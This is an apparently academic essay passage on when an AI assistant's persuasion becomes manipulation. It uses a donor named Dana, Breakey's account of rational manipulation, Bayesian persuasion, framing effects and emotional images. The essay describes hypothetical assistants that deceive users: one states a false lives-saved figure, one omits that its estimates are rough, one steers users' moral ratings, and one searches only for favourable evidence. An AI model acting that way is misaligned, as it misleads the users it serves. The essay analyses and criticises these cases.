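Bovens discusses a similar difficulty with nudges through the fable of the fox who stops wanting grapes that he can't reach. If the fox still likes other juicy summer fruit, his new attitude to the grapes doesn't fit his other preferences. If he stops liking all such fruit, his preferences are coherent again. And if he ignores the grapes even after someone lowers the vine, his change of preference has lasted. Bovens regards a change that is both coherent and lasting as genuine, and thinks that a preference can be fully rational even if the person didn't acquire it autonomously. However, he is "slightly nervous" about applying this to nudges that benefit society when the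 person sees no benefit to herself. One of his examples is giving to charity.

He is right to be nervous. Dana's new values are coherent and have lasted for a year, but this may be partly because she learned from the argument to treat every later objection as a symptom of selfishness. If she hears that her brother can't pay his rent, she will discount it before considering it.

A better approach is to ask the earlier and the later Dana about the method instead of the conclusion. The earlier Dana may not be able to judge fairly what she will come to value, but she can say what kinds of influence she would let change her. She might agree to hear a strong argument along with the best objections to it, and refuse one that comes with an instruction to ignore objections. The later Dana can check whether the assistant kept to those terms. The man who despised his neighbours might likewise agree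 to hear true accounts of them, although he wouldn't agree to like them. This approach won't help with someone who refuses to listen to anything, but it distinguishes most moral education from most indoctrination.

### When an assistant measures its own choice of arguments

These problems matter most for an assistant that tries to serve users' informed preferences. It can't put every user in semi-ideal conditions, so it might show Dana some arguments, watch how she reacts, and infer what she would want if she were fully informed.

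Suppose the assistant knows ten sound arguments for giving and ten for keeping the money, but has room for only three in a conversation. Each argument states a *pro tanto* reason, so all twenty can be sound at once. Dana may want to give if she sees three arguments for giving, and to keep the money if she sees three for keeping it. In either case, the assistant would record the result as her informed preference, even though it depended on which arguments the assistant chose. The error could also grow, because the assistant might use that recorded preference to decide which arguments she would find relevant next time.

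The ethics coach that steered users up or down the nine-point scale is an extreme case. If it had treated each user's final rating as an informed preference, it would have mistaken the effect of its own instructions for the user's own view wherever the steering worked.

Developers can check for this by randomly assigning, say, a thousand users with similar starting views to different selections and orders of sound arguments. If 70 per cent of one group then want to give and only 30 per cent of another do, the difference comes from what the assistant showed them, and the assistant shouldn't claim to know what any of them would want if informed. If the groups agree, such a claim is much safer, although all the selections might still leave out the same important argument.

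Predicting the results of longer reflection doesn't avoid the problem. Tarsney mentions work by Owain Evans and colleagues that trains AI on a small number of slow, careful human judgments and a larger number of quick ones. An assistant could learn a lot this way about what people conclude when they take their time. But the people who made the careful judgments also read some arguments and not others, in a particular order, and a system that learned to predict their judgments perfectly would reproduce any effect of that selection and order.

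### How the six replies fare

Reply F fails the effectiveness test, since Dana would drop the argument if she learned that a $10 net doesn't usually save a life. By Tarsney's definition, the reply is deceptive about how many lives she can save, but it may not be manipulative about her choice. If she would endorse giving the $5,500 under semi-ideal conditions, and would have kept it without the reply, then reply F leads her to do what she would endorse. This is a weakness of judging influence only by the choice it leads to. The acceptance test does better, because Dana can be glad that she gave the money and still object to the false figure.

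Much the same is true of reply C. It probably deceives Dana about how reliable the estimates are, but whether it manipulates her choice depends on whether she would endorse the gift anyway. Cohen cites Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deceptive when there is a clear expectation that the speaker will provide it. Dana asked for advice and has good reason to expect an adviser to mention how rough its figures are. She probably wouldn't accept the omission once she knew about it, even if she didn't regret the gift.

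Reply A brings her closest to semi-ideal conditions, and the assistant could explain everything about how it wrote the reply. It should also be willing to tell her that it had to put one side first, and to repeat the arguments in the opposite order.

Reply E's appeal is open because Dana can see the photograph and knows what it is for. Its legitimacy depends on whether it makes her more willing to give than she would think right on reflection. In reply D, a watchful Dana could turn "allow about one death a year" back into "save about one life a year", so the wording meets Bovens's standard. But if the wording stops influencing her as soon as she does this, it fails the effectiveness test.

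Reply B would lose little if the assistant told Dana why it chose the argument. The argument would be just as sound, and she would probably accept being reminded of a belief that bears on her question. But on Tarsney's definition, the reply's legitimacy depends on Dana as well as on the argument. Moving her from 0.3 to 0.5 is legitimate if she would settle at 0.6. Another user might hold the same belief about children but have several relatives to support, and settle at 0.2. Reply B would deceive that user if it had the same effect, and the assistant may not be able to tell reliably which user it is talking to.

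## Whether a sound argument chosen for one person still informs

Replies B and C contain the same sound argument, which the assistant picked both times because it suits Dana. A defender of the assistant can say that she has learned something true, regardless of who chose the argument or why. A critic can say that she has learned only what was likely to move her. Both may be right, because Dana can learn something true and still end up with a worse idea of what she ought to do.

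### Anna, Bob and the missing facts

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position, but she thinks he would be wrong to react that way, so she doesn't mention them. She gives him only accurate and relevant reasons for a view she sincerely holds.

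Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It occurs when all of these conditions hold:

1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of some true information, or some argument, that she suspects Bob would take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention it, because she worries that it would mislead him into rejecting the thesis.
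5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

If Anna had skipped the same facts only to avoid red herrings, without trying to win, she would not meet the first condition. Mentioning them in the fine print so that Bob overlooks them still counts as suppression. Breakey doesn't think behaviour is acceptable just because it doesn't meet one of the conditions.

Reply C fits the definition on the most sympathetic reading, in which the assistant's developers sincerely believe that Dana ought to give and worry that the sentence about rough estimates would put her off for a bad reason. An assistant that would argue for anything that brought in donations wouldn't meet the second condition, but failing that condition hardly makes it better.

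Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob, first of all because he hasn't consented to what she is doing. He agreed to a discussion, but he presumably wants to decide using everything he would consider relevant, and she is holding some of it back. Breakey draws on B. J. Diggs, who wrote that people who try to persuade, rather than just advise, present their case as thorough and so take on more responsibility for it. Bob finds Anna convincing partly because her case seems complete. Her method fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it can't work if Bob understands it and agrees to it.

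Anna also fails to respect Bob's epistemic autonomy, which is his ability to weigh reasons for himself. She has decided that he would reason badly about fetal development, so she does that part of the reasoning for him. Even if she is right, Bob may come across the facts next week and have no answer to them. He also loses the chance to make a mistake and learn from it, and if he discovers what she did, he will probably trust her less. Anna never hears what he would have said about the facts, so she can't find out whether she was the one who was mistaken.

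Breakey's remaining objection is about personal autonomy, a person's control over their own life. Even if Anna reasoned much better than Bob, she wouldn't be entitled to run his life for him, because that is what Bob's own judgment is for. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij has argued that interfering with someone's inquiry doesn't harm their autonomy when true beliefs matter only as a means to something else, as they do for researchers testing a drug's safety. Breakey answers that this depends on what the people themselves value, and that people do value making up their own minds. Dana may care a great deal about working out for herself how she ought to live, even though she probably cares very little about working out the price of a malaria net for herself.

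### Whether it can be right to manage what people know

Epistemic paternalism is the practice of controlling the information people receive in order to give them more accurate beliefs. Alvin Goldman's examples include rules that stop jurors from hearing about a defendant's past misconduct. Rational manipulation is a form of epistemic paternalism, but these rules are not rational manipulation, because courts tell jurors that such rules exist.

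Stephen John goes further, arguing that experts have an ethical reason to hide some of the workings of science. He thinks ordinary people misunderstand how science works. When they learn that scientists exclude some data or cling to a theory, which he considers normal and respectable, they wrongly lose confidence in the results, as some people did about global warming after the "climategate" controversy.

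A developer could defend reply C in the same way. Many people hear "extremely rough" as "worthless", but a rough estimate can be too low as well as too high. If Dana's gift were equally likely to save half a life or one and a half lives a year, it would still save one a year on average. A donor who kept her money only because she heard the word "rough" would be making a mistake, and reply C would prevent it.

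Breakey replies that John treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that wanting people to believe the truth gives nobody a special licence to deceive them. A more practical objection to Reply C is that the assistant could tell Dana that the true figure may be higher or lower, and that this uncertainty doesn't by itself make the gift less worthwhile. Breakey accepts that someone writing for a wide audience can't address every reader's concerns. But the assistant is writing only for Dana, and if it can predict that the sentence would put her off, it knows her well enough to explain it.

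David Godden suggests that epistemic paternalism is justified if it leaves people better able to reason, so that they can later understand and endorse what someone did to them. Breakey thinks this may justify a school in choosing what to teach young children, but he doubts that a single act of manipulation could have this effect on an adult. Keeping rough estimates from Dana, for example, doesn't teach her how to interpret them.

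Breakey also considers the defence that people accept plenty of non-rational influence, such as catchy jingles and attractive models in advertisements, so it seems inconsistent to object to Anna's. He answers that we expect jingles and can step back from them to think. Bob can't protect himself from Anna by thinking harder, because she has interfered with the material he is thinking about.

The omission also can't be defended by saying that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked the facts up. He doesn't know that anything is missing, and we don't excuse liars just because their victims could have checked. Breakey makes an exception for evidence the listener already has. By this standard, an assistant that never mentions the food bank Dana told it about isn't rationally manipulating her, since she can bring it up herself. By Noggle's stricter account of attention, it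 would be wrong to try to keep her from thinking about something she knows.

Finally, Anna might say that the result matters more than her method. Breakey accepts that good consequences may justify rational manipulation in rare and urgent cases where the stakes are very high. The stakes in Dana's case are high, because her gift might save a life every year, but her question is common and not urgent. An assistant that made an exception every time someone asked about giving to charity would have a general policy of leaving things out.

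### Known advocates and limited time

Breakey's fifth condition excuses people whose audience knows what to expect. Persuading is a recognised part of a politician's or salesperson's job, and nobody expects them to argue for the other side, though they still shouldn't lie. People who are openly trying to win a quarrel give fair warning by how they behave. A scientist needn't raise conspiracy theories, because anyone who wants to discuss them should know to ask someone else. In each case the listener can decide whether to take part and look elsewhere for what is missing.

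So a chatbot called "Fundraising Assistant" on a charity's website could give Dana only the case for giving, but her own assistant, which also plans her budget, could not. Breakey chose the word "compelling" because many cases are less clear than these. One of his examples is buying a car from a close friend who sells them. The buyer may reasonably assume that the friendship comes first and that the friend will mention anything relevant to the purchase. An assistant that has helped Dana with her finances for a year would be in a similar position if its developer made a deal with a charity. A notice about the deal in the terms of service wouldn't give her a compelling reason to expect one-sided advice.

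Breakey also allows people to emphasise what they consider most important, and to leave out objections when they run out of time. But he says this excuse "only goes so far". In a long discussion, or a series of them, the persuader eventually has a chance to mention the missing evidence. Someone who still leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener, is rationally manipulating them.

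Lack of time stops being an excuse sooner for an AI assistant than for Anna, because the assistant can write another paragraph in seconds. The limit is how much Dana is willing to read, and the assistant can ask her in one sentence whether she would like to hear the other side. Lack of time therefore never excused reply C, which is only a sentence shorter than reply B. It does excuse reply B for not discussing every other use of the money in its first few paragraphs. But suppose Dana asks five follow-up questions, and the assistant uses each answer to add another argument for giving. By then it has had room for the strongest reason against giving, so lack of space can't explain the omission. If an assistant remembers past conversations, we should count the room it had in all of them.

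### What selection does to evidence

The exception for known advocates makes sense only if listeners can adjust for what an advocate leaves out. A simplified example shows how much they should adjust.

Suppose five independent considerations bear on a claim, such as that Dana ought to give. Each has a 0.6 probability of favouring the claim if the claim is true, and a 0.4 probability if it is false. Dana initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Each favourable consideration multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Three of the five considerations favour the claim and two count against it.

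| What Dana sees | How she interprets it | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | As the full set | 1.5³ ÷ 1.5² = 1.5 | 0.60 |
| The three favourable ones | At face value | 1.5³ = 3.375 | 0.77 |
| One favourable one | At face value | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| One favourable one | As coming from a speaker who always shows one if any exists | 0.990 ÷ 0.922 = 1.07 | 0.52 |

The full set of considerations supports the claim only slightly. If Dana sees only the three favourable ones and forgets to ask about the rest, she becomes much too confident, even though all three are genuine.

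The last two rows differ only in how the speaker chose. If the speaker picks one of the five at random and it favours the claim, Dana should move to 0.60. But a speaker who wants to persuade her will look through all five for a favourable one. The chance that all five are unfavourable is 0.4⁵, or about 0.010, if the claim is true, and 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, if it is false. The speaker will therefore find a favourable one with a probability of 0.990 if the claim is true and 0.922 if it is false. Since the speaker was likely to find one either way, seeing it should hardly change Dana's mind.

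An argument from a more capable speaker is even weaker evidence. If the speaker can search twenty considerations instead of five, the chance of finding a favourable one is above 0.9999 even if the claim is false, so Dana's credence should stay at almost exactly 0.50. An assistant that can argue well for nearly any position therefore gives her almost no evidence for a position just by producing a good argument for it.

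Dana can correct for the assistant's selection if she knows how it chooses. If she knows that there are five considerations and that the assistant shows her every favourable one, then when she sees three she can infer that the other two are unfavourable and arrive at 0.60, just as if she had seen them all. If she knows only that the assistant shows three favourable considerations whenever it has at least three, she should move to 0.68. This supports Breakey's fifth condition, since an omission that misleads someone who expects a full account may not mislead someone who expects an advocate. But Dana would have to know the assistant's rule and roughly how many considerations it had to choose from, and she usually knows neither.

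### An honest investigation designed to persuade

Even a listener who knows exactly how the speaker selects evidence isn't fully protected. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she reasons perfectly. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full outcome, whatever it is.

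Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With an investigation that always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 in every 100. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing a less accurate investigation, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or one half, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. (If she didn't, the prosecutor would need only slightly fewer false results.) She convicts 60 defendants in every 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

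This works because the judge would acquit by default. The prosecutor loses nothing by making her more certain that someone is innocent, so he can accept clear evidence of innocence in 40 cases in return for evidence of guilt that is just strong enough to convict in the other 60. The judge gains nothing. She convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right in 70 cases out of 100, as she would have been if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

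The prosecutor isn't rationally manipulating the judge by Breakey's definition. The judge knows he is an advocate, and he doesn't withhold any evidence, since he never carried out the tests that would have told them more. His influence also passes the effectiveness test for transparency, because it works on someone who knows all about it.

An assistant with a search tool could do something similar to Dana. It might look up how many lives malaria nets save, but not whether the charity can use more money this year or how people on her salary cope with giving a tenth, and then report everything it found. Breakey says that persuaders have no duty to scour their minds for evidence against their view. That is reasonable for Anna, who is talking from memory, but too lenient for an assistant that decides what to look up, because it could avoid finding anything it would need to withhold. So besides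 not hiding evidence, the assistant should search for reasons against its conclusion about as hard as it searches for reasons in favour.

### Arguments that Dana can check

None of this affects a proof that Dana can check for herself. In the calculation, a favourable consideration had a 0.4 probability of being found even if the claim was false. For a sound argument that probability is zero, because a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. A single sound argument therefore raises the probability of the claim to 1, however hard the speaker looked for it and however many other arguments the speaker discarded.

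Once Dana has checked the premises of reply B, the way the assistant chose it gives her no reason to doubt its conclusion. But the conclusion states only a *pro tanto* reason, so how the assistant chose the reply still matters when she weighs that reason against others.

The calculation also oversimplifies moral reasons by giving each consideration a fixed weight, when some facts change how much another reason weighs. Suppose a billionaire has promised to pay for every net the charity can distribute this year. That promise removes most of Dana's reason to give to that charity, whereas her future or her brother's rent would be a separate reason to keep her money. An assistant that left out the promise would mislead her about the strength of the reason it had given her.

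The sentence missing from reply C states a fact of this kind. The estimate's reliability affects how strong a reason it gives her, and she can't make up for the omission by thinking carefully about other ways to use the money. But if reply B leaves out her savings, she can remember them herself.

What Dana already knows also affects the result. Suppose she knows the two considerations against giving, because they concern her own life, but has never heard the three in favour. If an assistant shows her only those three, she then knows all five and arrives at 0.60. If it instead gave everyone the same balanced answer, with one argument on each side, she would know two reasons against and one in favour, and would arrive at 0.40. Choosing arguments for a particular person can therefore give her a more accurate view than a standard answer would, provided the assistant chooses what she lacks and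 is right about what she already knows.

### Arguing from the listener's values

Tailoring an argument often means fitting it to someone's values as well as to gaps in their knowledge. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews research on one way to do this, which is to argue for a position the listener would normally oppose by appealing to the listener's own moral values. For example, someone might tell American conservatives that gay Americans are proud and patriotic, rather than that they deserve equal rights. In one study, liberals were more supportive of military spending after reading that the military helps to overcome income inequality and racial discrimination. In another, when researchers reframed charities' messages, liberals gave more to charities seen as conservative and conservatives gave more to charities seen as liberal. Feinberg and Willer also mention some studies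 with inconsistent results.

People seldom do this unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer offered a cash prize for persuading political opponents, fewer than 10 per cent of participants wrote an argument based on their opponents' values. Some may refuse on principle, since arguing from values they don't hold can feel unethical or seem to endorse those values. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 liberals in the United States whether they would use the technique. Those who opposed it were worried about their integrity, while those who supported it thought it would work. But when Feinberg and Willer had participants choose between two ready-made arguments, 80 per cent of the liberals and 94 per cent of the conservatives who recognised the reframed one as more persuasive were willing to send it. This suggests that people seldom use such arguments mainly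 because they are difficult to write, and an AI assistant removes that difficulty.

The political theorist Keith Dowding would restrict which arguments a speaker may choose for a listener. In *Power and Persuasion* (2015), he proposes two conditions for distinguishing persuasion from manipulation, one about reasons the speaker and listener share and one about the speaker's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, these conditions prohibit appeals to reasons the speaker doesn't accept and to emotions the speaker doesn't share. Dowding concedes that perhaps no real persuasion fully meets them, and treats them as a standard for judging how manipulative it is.

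The restriction explains why it was wrong for Jones to quote Scripture to religious voters without believing in it. But it also seems to rule out cases that don't look like manipulation, such as an atheist helping a religious friend work out what her faith implies about a promise she made.

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, gives a political example of the same thing, which he calls "reasoning from conjecture". We start from what we believe to be another person's basic doctrine and try to show that they can accept a reasonable political conception of justice, even if they think otherwise. For instance, someone might suggest to a religious citizen that toleration is among the limits God sets to our liberty. Rawls says we offer this ground as one the citizen could assert, without asserting it ourselves. Schwartzman defends the practice against objections about insincerity,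 cultural imperialism and whether people have the authority to reason this way.

Unlike Rawls's speaker, Jones lets his audience think he holds the premise himself. An assistant can avoid this fault by attributing the premise to the user. It can tell Dana, "You've said that every child's life matters equally, and if so...", instead of asserting, "Every child's life matters equally, so..." Suppose Dana's colleague Priya thinks that people owe most to their own religious community, and the assistant argues that she should support a malaria clinic her church runs. If it asserts each user's premise, it tells Dana that distance doesn't matter and Priya that closeness does, and at least one of them could fairly complain. If it attributes the premises, they could compare their replies and find no contradiction.

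This is also easier to apply to software than Dowding's requirement of common reasons. It isn't clear that an AI system accepts any moral reasons. If it doesn't, the requirement would bar it from offering Dana any, even the balanced ones in reply A. If it does accept ten reasons for giving, the requirement alone would not stop it from sending only the most effective one.

### Tailoring for understanding and tailoring for assent

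An assistant can fit an argument to Dana to help her see why something is a reason, or to get her to agree. The same words often do both, since people are more likely to accept an argument they understand. Klenk's counterfactual test is meant to separate these aims by considering what the assistant would have done with an unsound argument. But two assistants might refuse to use unsound arguments and still differ in which sound ones they choose.

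Research on moral reframing suggests why we can't tell from an argument's success alone whether it informed the person. Feinberg and Willer report evidence that reframing works because people see how the position fits their values, and also evidence that it works because the message seems to come from someone on their own side. In one study, conservatives who read reframed appeals about the environment were persuaded largely because they thought the values came from a conservative source. People who see how the position fits their values learn something about the argument, while those who respond to the apparent source are deferring to their impression of the speaker. That impression would be false if the speaker were an AI that had changed its vocabulary to match theirs.

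One way to tell the difference is to check whether the assistant tailors the objections too. An assistant helping Dana understand will use what it knows about her to find the best reason against giving, such as her brother's rent, as readily as the best reason in favour. An assistant steering her towards agreement will offer a personal argument for giving and only a generic remark about "other priorities" against it. Developers could test this by having the assistant argue each side to the same simulated user and comparing how much of the user's history each argument uses.

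It also matters whether the assistant tells Dana when her values support another option more strongly than the one it recommends. Suppose it recommends malaria nets. By GiveWell's estimates, vitamin A supplements save lives more cheaply, so her belief about children supports them even more strongly. An assistant explaining what her belief implies will mention the supplements, but one using the belief to raise money for nets will leave them out.

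Feinberg and Willer hope that moral reframing will help political opponents understand each other, because a speaker has to learn what the other side cares about before reframing an argument. They acknowledge that the Third Reich and the Khmer Rouge won support by appealing to people's values. Their hope is harder to extend to AI, because if an assistant writes a campaign's reframed messages, nobody in the campaign has to learn anything about the people who receive them.

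Reply B looks like tailoring for understanding, at least as a first reply, since it uses a relevant belief of Dana's and invites her to object. But it is little evidence that her reason to give outweighs the others, because an assistant this capable could almost always have found a good argument for giving. Reply B would be better if the assistant also told her that it covers only one side and offered to set out the strongest case against giving. If she accepts and the assistant gives her a weak case when it knows a stronger one, it has started to tailor for assent.

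Dana learns from Reply C that she has a reason to give, but not how much that reason should count. None of Breakey's exceptions covers the omission, because she didn't already know what was in the missing sentence, there was plenty of room for it, and nothing suggested that her assistant was acting as an advocate. Tailoring makes the omission worse, since the assistant used information about Dana both to find an argument she would accept and to predict which true sentence might stop her from acting on it.

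## How framing and emotional appeals change the answer

The assistant leaves out a fact in reply C but not in replies D and E, which may still change Dana's answer. Reply D gives her the same figures as reply A in different words, and reply E adds a photograph and a story to an argument that doesn't depend on them.

### Two ways of stating the same risk

A surgeon can tell patients that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent mortality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear the survival rate. This is a framing effect, in which equivalent descriptions lead people to different choices. Since patients would learn the same thing from either description, it is hard to explain the difference in their choices as a response to a reason.

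The surgeon's wording can tell the patient something, because people often talk about survival when they want to recommend an operation. The patient might sensibly take the hint, but he would be deferring to a recommendation the surgeon never openly made, and he couldn't ask what it was based on. If an assistant picks its wording by predicting what will make Dana give, any such hint is also misleading, because the assistant never judged that giving was best.

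Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberately framing a choice isn't manipulative, because the surgeon has to use some frame. The encyclopedia entry gives an analogy in reply. A man on his way to a job interview is in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, and the fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse him.

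This is a good answer to the argument from unavoidability, but it doesn't tell the surgeon which frame to use. The man on the subway could have tried to keep still, but the surgeon can't state a risk without framing it somehow. She could toss a coin for each patient. That would stop her from pushing them all towards the operation, but each would still be pushed one way or the other. As with the order of arguments, it would be better to choose the wording that helps the patient understand. For example, she might use survival rates if the patient is comparing the operation with a drug and knows only the drug's survival rate.

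### Whether Dana should hear both frames

The obvious remedy is to say both that 90 patients in 100 survive and that 10 die, so the patient can see that the two figures describe the same group of people. The order might still influence him, but he can reread the sentence. An assistant could go further by asking Dana what she thinks after each version and telling her if her answers differ. She would then know that her view isn't settled, and the assistant would have reason not to record her latest answer as her informed preference.

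This works only if the two versions are equivalent. The surgical percentages are, because every patient either survives or dies. But in reply A the assistant tells Dana that she would *save* about one life a year by giving, and in reply D that she would *allow* about one death a year by keeping the money. Both rest on the same fact, that about one fewer person will die each year if she gives. "Save" suggests that keeping the money is normal and giving is generous, while "allow" suggests that giving is normal and that she would fail someone by keeping the money.

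Ines, who thinks distance makes no moral difference, would say that "allow" is accurate because Dana knows what her money could do. Omar would say that it makes her sound like a lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown, when thousands of other people could have given the money just as easily. If the assistant used both words, it would be treating them as neutral ways to state the same fact, even though each one assumes a different answer to part of Dana's question.

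Disputes about abortion involve the same difficulty. Rini (2018), in *Abortion, Ultrasound, and Moral Persuasion*, quotes a Nebraska state senator who wanted to give information to "a mother who is in a desperate situation". Rini writes of "a woman seeking abortion". People who think a fetus is a child will find "mother" accurate, and many others will find it loaded. Noggle lists loaded language as one way to create an impression without asserting anything. But the senator may have used the word simply because he believed it was correct.

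The assistant should therefore state the facts in words that both sides accept, and present the disputed claim as a claim. It could tell Dana that about one fewer person will die each year if she gives. It could add that some people would call keeping the money "allowing a death", while others think she is no more responsible than anyone else who could have paid. This is longer and less moving than reply D, but Dana can see what she is being asked to accept and can disagree with it. When there is no wording that both sides accept, the assistant can use the user's word and mention that others would object to it.

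### Whether feelings distort moral judgment

On one influential view, people reason best when they keep their emotions out of it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects this view and says it treats emotions like "gusts of wind", which move a person without any vision of an object or beliefs about it. If emotions were like that, the photograph in reply E couldn't improve Dana's reasoning, even if it led her to the right answer.

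Nussbaum argues that emotions are about something and represent it as good or bad for a person's life. Alison Jaggar points out that people have a good deal of control over how their emotions affect them. Someone upset by a situation can think about it differently, for instance as necessary for some larger good. Noggle draws on Ronald de Sousa's related idea that emotions make some things stand out from everything else a person could attend to. Fear directs attention to an approaching tornado, and joy to the fact that all six lottery numbers match. On this view, a person without feelings wouldn't necessarily reason better, because she would have trouble working out what to reason about.

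Fear can make even a harmless spider stand out, so we need a way to tell which appeals to emotion are legitimate. Noggle's ideals for emotions suggest that an appeal is acceptable if the feeling it evokes suits the facts in kind and strength. In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with two friends. One of them, Paul, dislikes her and tries to make the other angry with her. Some sadness would be fitting, but anger wouldn't, because Mary had no choice.

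This fittingness test is easiest to apply when a feeling depends on a false belief. If the child in reply E's photograph is a healthy model, Dana's pity for her illness is a mistake whatever Dana owes to strangers. It is harder to judge whether a feeling is of the right kind, and harder still to judge whether it has the right strength. Anger at Mary is unfitting only because she isn't to blame, and people often disagree about blame. On strength, Noggle concedes that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or annoyance, or for shame or regret, and he doubts there is an objective standard. So Ines and Omar can't use the test to settle their disagreement about reply E, because applying it already requires a view of how much a stranger's child should matter to Dana.

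A feeling can also suit its object and still be a poor guide to action. A child's death warrants enormous grief, but if Dana felt that grief for every child who dies of malaria, she couldn't function. Feeling it for only one of them wouldn't help her decide how to divide $5,500 between charities. For reply E to be acceptable, the feeling must both fit the child's situation and lead Dana to give that situation reasonable weight in her decision.

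### When a picture offers a reason

Rini imagines a future American president who is about to approve a drone strike on a camp where suspected terrorists are keeping orphans as human shields. The strike will almost certainly kill some of the children. An aide asks the president to look at satellite photographs of their faces before she decides. Rini thinks the president ought to look, even if the strike turns out to be right. The president already knows there are children in the camp, but the photographs can help her appreciate that they are more than numbers.

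Rini argues that a picture can be a reason, even though it only depicts something, because the context can make clear what follows from it. A photograph of a chemical dump isn't by itself a reason for or against anything. But if someone has just suggested a picnic there, showing them the photograph is at least as good an objection as a verbal one.

On Rini's account, a picture can offer a reason when the viewer understands how it bears on her choice and the persuader wants her to think about it. If the persuader would be just as satisfied with a reflexive reaction, the picture influences her without offering a reason.

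Rini agrees with Paul Lauritzen that we can also judge pictures by their accuracy and by whether people use them consistently. For example, some opponents of abortion point to the visible limbs of a late fetus as evidence that it is a person. They say nothing about pictures of early embryos, which show no limbs, though they regard those embryos as persons too.

Rini uses this account to argue that a woman seeking an abortion sometimes ought to look at ultrasound images of her fetus, because she owes a hearing to people who sincerely disagree with her. Rini firmly believes that abortion is permissible and found this conclusion repellent at first. The duty leaves a lot to the woman's discretion. By late 2017, three American states required clinics to show the images to every woman seeking an abortion. Rini considers such laws unjust because a state that forces images on a woman shows no respect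 for her judgment. Similarly, the assistant should ask Dana whether she wants to see the photograph before showing it.

Pictures don't seem to overpower most people who choose to look at them. Rini cites a study of more than 15,000 visits to an abortion provider, in which 98.4 per cent of the women who chose to see their ultrasound images went ahead with the abortion. The researchers found no effect on women who were highly certain of their decision, and a small one on those who were less certain. Heidi Giebel argues that when viewers do come to think abortion is wrong, their new judgment is presumptively rational whether it results from empathy, cognitive bias or the type of thinking involved, so a critic has to show what went wrong.

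A picture can mislead by leaving something out. Kelland and Macleod (2015), in *When is it legitimate to use images in moral arguments?*, accept that pictures can have a place in moral argument, but object to the pictures of aborted fetuses in anti-abortion campaigns. As Rini reports their argument, these pictures bias viewers by leaving out the woman whose body the fetus was in. Rini sees some merit in this but thinks that an ultrasound image does place the fetus inside the woman's body. She suspects that whether people find such images misleading depends largely on what they already think about abortion. Sarah McGrath gives pictures a qualified defence in *Normative ethics, conversion, and pictures as tools of moral persuasion*. She observes that people may not want others to see pictures that would change their minds, but considers this hardly a principled objection.

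Rini and McGrath are right that we shouldn't call a picture misleading just because we dislike its effect. But people on both sides can recognise some omissions. For example, the president can see the faces of the children her strike would kill, but not those of the people the terrorists will kill if she calls it off, because nobody knows yet who they will be.

Reply E has a similar problem. If the nets Dana donates are effective, the children they protect won't catch malaria, and nobody will know which of them would have died. So the sick child in the photograph is not one of the children her gift would save, and the assistant should tell her that.

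### Farms, cigarette packets and the Golden Rule

Suppose someone shows a friend pictures of animals suffering in factory farms to persuade her to become a vegetarian. Galley, following Rini, counts this as offering reasons. The pictures may well inform her, because many people have never seen inside such a farm. But she probably can't tell whether she is looking at a typical farm or the worst in the country. She might also mistake disgust at blood for pity, even though a photograph of heart surgery could disgust her just as much.

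Most smokers learn nothing new from graphic health warnings, but the warnings are easier to defend. A smoker doesn't want lung disease, so she and the health authority agree about whose interests are at stake and roughly how much those interests matter. The warning helps her give the risk the weight she already thinks it deserves. It could still mislead her if it made a rare disease look common.

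Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule provides no picture, so the listener has to imagine the situation herself, and she can then imagine it from someone else's position. Dana can think about being the parent of a child with malaria, and then about being her unemployed brother when the rent is due. A photograph of one child doesn't encourage her to switch positions like this. The assistant could make up for that by describing just as vividly what the gift would mean for her and her brother.

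### One child and many children

Defenders of reply E usually argue that people don't really grasp a figure such as "one life a year" until they see a child's face. Critics usually object that the face makes one child count for more than many others. People tend to give more help to a specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect.

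Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at an American university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey. They then gave each person a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. The average donations were:

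| Letter | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. In a second experiment with 99 people, it made no detectable difference whether the lesson described people as reacting more strongly to individuals or less strongly to statistics, so changing the frame doesn't always change what people do.

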